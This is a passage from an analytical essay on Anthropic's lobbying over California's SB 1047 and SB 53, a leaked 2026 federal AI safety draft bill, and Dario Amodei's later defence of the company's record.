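On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Four days later two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the Assembly about the amended version. They acknowledged "great improvements" and praised the new public reporting requirements, but concluded the bill "even as amended" would harm the national interest. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature to support such a law, the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, and the subject should be left to the federal government. They also said they would support the whistleblower protections,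 which Anthropic had wanted to narrow.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and warned about the effects on open models and small businesses, but did not discuss the amendments. A coalition of technology groups told Newsom that the amended bill remained "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill", but he still objected to regulating the technology's hypothetical risks instead of particular applications.

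These objections were to the bill's basic principle, that California should hold developers responsible for catastrophic risks from their largest models. Anthropic accepted that principle, so meeting its requests could not satisfy people who rejected the principle itself. Amodei's tone also cannot explain Lofgren and Eshoo's opposition, because they wrote two days before he did.

The concessions may still have been useful. One forum participant later argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and could not think of anyone a stronger bill would have won over. Wiener also had to get the bill through a committee whose job was to consider its cost. But the amendments did not bring in the industry support that might have justified them.

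The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed the earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, so opposition there grew while the bill became milder, but months of lobbying between the two votes make it difficult to isolate the effect of the amendments. The decision was effectively Newsom's alone, because the Assembly's 48 votes were fewer than the 54 needed to override a veto, and the legislature had not overridden any governor's veto since 1979.

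### AI company employees and the governor's decision

On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, publicly backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks and put reasonable safeguards in place.

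One signatory was Jan Leike, a senior Anthropic researcher who had led safety work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in May 2024. He supported the bill without the reservations in Amodei's letter. However, the total includes current and former employees of several companies, so it does not show how many Anthropic employees disagreed with Amodei.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He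 wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's reasoning had little in common with Anthropic's complaints. Anthropic had defended the focus on expensive models because it spared smaller developers. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for "proactive guardrails", which is closer to the bill's original approach than to the deterrence model. He also accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

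Newsom's veto message clearly resembles Amodei's letter on one point. Newsom wrote that adaptability was critical and that strategies for dealing with catastrophic harm were "rapidly evolving". Amodei had used almost the same words five weeks earlier to explain why regulation should be adaptable. Newsom or his staff may have drawn on the letter, but the idea was common in the debate, and Lofgren and Eshoo had also told state leaders that the science was immature. Newsom reached the opposite conclusion from Amodei, who thought the amended bill was probably flexible enough to be worth having.

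Supporters doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons in the veto message. In the sponsors' press release, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this advice while there was still time to change the text. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill, argued that hardly anyone wanted SB 1047 to cover small models and that Newsom had no plan for a stricter law. It attributed the veto to wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, a Newsom ally who had given $200,000 to the campaign against the governor's 2021 recall.

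That account comes from one side and is partly guesswork about motives. But its sources had good reason to be angry with anyone who had damaged the bill, and they did not hold Anthropic responsible. The blog's author did write that the company "dithered" before supporting it. A year later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* likewise attributed the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying.

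A firmer letter from Anthropic might still have helped. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was the bill's only prominent champion at the head of a leading AI company, and a plain request from Amodei would have made it harder for opponents to present the industry as united. But Newsom vetoed the bill despite support from unions, prominent AI researchers and, in the sponsors' polling, 77 percent of California voters. Nothing made public in 2024 indicates that one more endorsement would have changed his mind, though Amodei made claims in 2026 about a call to the governor.

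## 2025 to December 2026: how the episode was used in judging Anthropic

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk. It wrote that it had considered "the lessons learned" from SB 1047, and it praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the July 2024 version of SB 1047 better than the version Newsom vetoed, whose benefits Amodei had thought probably outweighed its costs.

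### Anthropic and SB 53

SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan (now called a framework), incident reports and whistleblower protections, and allowed fines for developers that broke their own published commitments. It left out the earlier bill's mandatory outside audits and liability provisions. California Assembly staff pointed out that it also had no equivalent of the duty to be able to shut a model down. Wiener described the change as a move from liability to transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

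Much of this resembles the deterrence model Anthropic proposed in 2024. But SB 53 has no rule on liability for a defective plan, so in that respect it is weaker than Anthropic's proposal.

Some saw SB 53 as proof that SB 1047 had required too much. AINews reported that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed the earlier bill, praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality". Others thought industry had diluted the law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by technology companies, and in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees it protected.

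SB 53's success is weak evidence about what could have passed in 2024. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on AI rules. Wiener wrote SB 53 to match their findings, so Newsom was signing something close to his own advisers' recommendations.

Anthropic also listed improvements it wanted, two of which contrast with its July 2024 letter. It now wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, whereas in 2024 it had asked for less precise testing plans. These requests are compatible, since a company can describe tests it has already run more easily than tests it will run months later. Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, which looks more like a change of mind, since in 2024 it had asked for the abolition of the Frontier Model Division.

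### The charges of November 2025

In November 2025 a member of an AI safety forum argued that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changed. Part of the argument was that Anthropic had lobbied hard to water down SB 1047, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than other AI companies only because of internal pressure. One reader thought this alone was "basically unforgiveable".

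A commenter defending Anthropic rated the three charges "complicated, false, and false". The commenter thought the company had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could, though Newsom vetoed the weaker bill too. When the reader asked for a link to an explanation, the commenter answered only that politics at this level requires expertise and a lot of context.

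The first charge is the best supported, by Anthropic's July letter and the amendments that followed it. "Complicated" is still a fair description, because one of the company's requests, that safety plans be made public, made the bill stricter.

No published document shows Anthropic trying to defeat the bill. Its July letter may have put the bill at risk, but a company that wanted the bill to fail could have opposed it openly, as Google and Meta did, instead of sending the governor a mildly favourable assessment.

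The charge about internal pressure is plausible but hard to test. According to one account, safety-minded staff urged the company to support the bill, and Jan Leike and other employees backed it publicly in September 2024. Their public statement came after Amodei's letter to the governor, so it could not have prompted the letter, though earlier arguments inside the company might have. Evidence that staff applied pressure would not rule out other reasons for the leaders' shift.

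The sceptical reader also asked how Anthropic's leaders could be so sure that the original bill was doomed, and whether strong support from one of about three major AI companies would have made so little difference. Amodei answered a year later, after a dispute about a different bill.

### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A company spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

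Safety advocates objected most to how the blocking would work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

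The draft required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

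Hashim credited the draft for its rules on company security and on models escaping their developers' control, but thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. In a related explanation, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. The fear had some basis, since Anthropic had by then been in open conflict with the federal government.

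People who remembered SB 1047 recognized the distrust of agencies and the test of imminent harm. The 2026 draft was more consequential because it would have preempted state laws, whereas a weak California law would have left other states free to pass stronger ones. According to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), Anthropic had told Congress in June to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic's critics did not think the draft met that condition.

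Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published policy framework would look like as legislation. He wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to turn into legal text. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company circulating a bill is showing legislators what it is asking for, and that the draft could become the starting point for negotiation even if Anthropic privately wanted more.

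### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's history

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay in which he set out five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Bullock responded on X that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. Amodei wrote a long reply in early December. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes the full reply in Chinese translation.

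Amodei thanked Bullock for his work but strongly disagreed with him. He promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It would also support waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and rules that hold back models when safety requires it. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He then defended the company's record, starting with SB 1047, which he called a formative experience.

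According to Amodei, Anthropic had quickly concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies hated it far more than they hated most legislation. He was fairly sure the original version never had a chance of becoming law. He thought advocates had misjudged this because they relied too much on social media and on one another.

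He decided to look for a compromise. For several weeks, while running a company of 500 people, he spent many hours a day reading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns and studying regulation in other industries. He also read informed sceptics, including Dean Ball. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its author and his team. Anthropic's lawyers helped him formalise one, and he wrote most of the letter proposing amendments.

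Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei believed this nearly worked, but the other companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict. Anthropic thought further concessions would leave a bill not worth supporting. The company published what he called a cautiously supportive letter, and he phoned the governor to repeat its position. He wrote that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, but the attacks from safety advocates surprised him more.

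### Could the original bill have become law?

Newsom's veto of the milder bill is the best evidence for Amodei's view. A governor who rejected a bill with no new regulator and few fines before harm occurred was unlikely to sign one with a new regulator and more of those fines. But the veto does not show that there was "never any chance". The legislature had not been the obstacle, and Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which Anthropic's amendments did not change. If he meant it, the bill's strictness was not the main problem. If the cause was pressure from investors, as some of the bill's supporters believed, a stricter bill might have increased that pressure, but the milder one did not remove it.

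The outcome also fits the claim that a bill needs at least one large AI company besides Anthropic to be neutral, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. Elon Musk's support for the bill counts against the claim unless xAI was too small to qualify. Amodei said that SB 53 followed the same pattern, and that Wiener had to compromise until one large AI company besides Anthropic was at least neutral, after which Newsom signed the bill. SB 53 was also much milder and followed the recommendations of the governor's own experts, so its success does not show which of these factors mattered.

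Amodei wrote that Anthropic was not yet a large company in 2024. He did not discuss the consequence that Anthropic's own support could not have met the condition in his rule. This helps him answer the charge that a more supportive letter in August would have saved the bill, but it also weakens the case for the July amendments. Under his rule, concessions to Anthropic could have saved the bill only if they also won over Google, Meta or OpenAI, and all three continued to oppose it.

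He might answer that nobody could know this in July, and that trying was reasonable. His account of asking other companies about their concerns fits Anthropic's argument in the July letter that a narrower bill would gain broader support. It may also help explain why the letter included matters remote from AI safety, such as cloud companies' checks on their customers. But these looked to the public like Anthropic's own demands.

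### What rests on Amodei's word

Hank Dempsey signed the July letter, and nothing published in 2024 identified Amodei as its main author. If Amodei's account is right, he was responsible for the request to narrow whistleblower protections and for much of the wording that angered advocates, and policy staff who misunderstood him weren't to blame for the letter. The long hours he describes make carelessness unlikely, but they are little evidence either way about his judgement.

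Amodei is also the only source for the attempt to soften industry opposition. The other companies' public positions are equally consistent with a failed private effort and with no effort at all. Google, Meta or OpenAI could say how close they came to dropping their opposition. The investor's threat also rests on Amodei's account alone, and he did not name the investor.

The phone call is most relevant to the charge that Anthropic did too little after August, because it would mean the company did more than publish a letter. But Amodei said he repeated Anthropic's position, which was a qualified assessment with no request to sign. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) interpreted the letter the same way Amodei now describes it. Amodei did not give details of what he said in the call, so it is unclear whether Newsom heard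 a request for his signature.

Wiener could confirm or correct the account of the negotiations, but he has his own connection to Anthropic. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026, after his campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that Anthropic substantially funds, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Wiener rejected criticism of the money and said the group backed him because he was the first lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation. He also opposes broad preemption of state laws, so he disagrees with the leaked draft despite the money.

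### Did advocates create their own opposition?

Amodei also criticized the advocates, who he felt had pushed a bill that was too strong and turned it into a factional fight on social media. He thought that in doing so they had unintentionally helped build a lasting coalition against regulation, which shaped AI politics in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic then put much of its effort into resisting federal preemption and funding opposition to Leading the Future, a political group backed by the AI industry.

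The record of 2024 offers limited support for this. Dean Ball's different reactions to the two bills show that some critics cared about the details and would accept a milder law. But the main opponents of SB 1047 still opposed it after Wiener weakened it. Large business and technology groups also opposed SB 53, which had none of the features Amodei considered excessive. Investors and companies with billions of dollars at stake had reason to organise against state regulation regardless of what advocates posted online.

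SB 1047 could still have made the coalition's founders organise sooner, or given them experience of working together. Showing this would require evidence from the founders about why they acted, and Amodei offered none. He presented the claim as an impression, so it deserves less weight than his account of events he took part in.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's policy in late 2026 goes well beyond what it wanted in 2024:

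| Question | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers choose their own tests | Mandatory testing and audits |
| Stopping a release | State acts when catastrophe is imminent | Rules can delay or block unsafe releases |
| Outside scrutiny | Published plans; no new regulator | Evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Speed of development | No limit requested | Waiting periods when AI helps build new AI |

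Amodei said nobody had pressed Anthropic to make this change. He wrote that in mid-2026 Anthropic became the first large AI company to support testing and audits that could block a release. That was slightly less than two years after August 2024, when he suggested to Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The timing is good evidence that he was not just inventing reasons in 2024 to put off regulation forever.

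It does not show that waiting was right, since a state regulator could have gained experience in the meantime. Anthropic also still distrusted officials. Lawfare reported that Amodei, in an essay before the leak, advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". The leaked draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards.

Amodei defended the role of the courts in his reply to Bullock. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may approve too much, because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process, and that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a court may be stricter in practice. He gave no example. The argument supports making an agency explain its decisions, but it does not justify having a judge give no weight to the agency's expertise, or the draft's instruction that the judge consider only the harm from blocking a model. It also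 does not address the delay while a court hears the case, which matters when the risk is imminent.

He took responsibility for the draft's mistakes. He wrote that it should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He had not read it because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. If he had, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047. The draft is therefore poor evidence of what he personally wanted, but it is still evidence of what Anthropic was willing to put before Congress. In October, the company's spokesperson had said that Congress should act on its policies.

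Amodei insisted that Anthropic's lobbying had always matched its published positions, though by his own account the preemption clause was a large exception. He took credit for helping Illinois pass what he called the strongest AI law in the country, but Hashim noted that the draft would have overridden Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic's position on a Massachusetts Senate proposal is better evidence for Bullock's view. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic backed it, splitting from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Bullock asked people to judge Anthropic by this sort of action.
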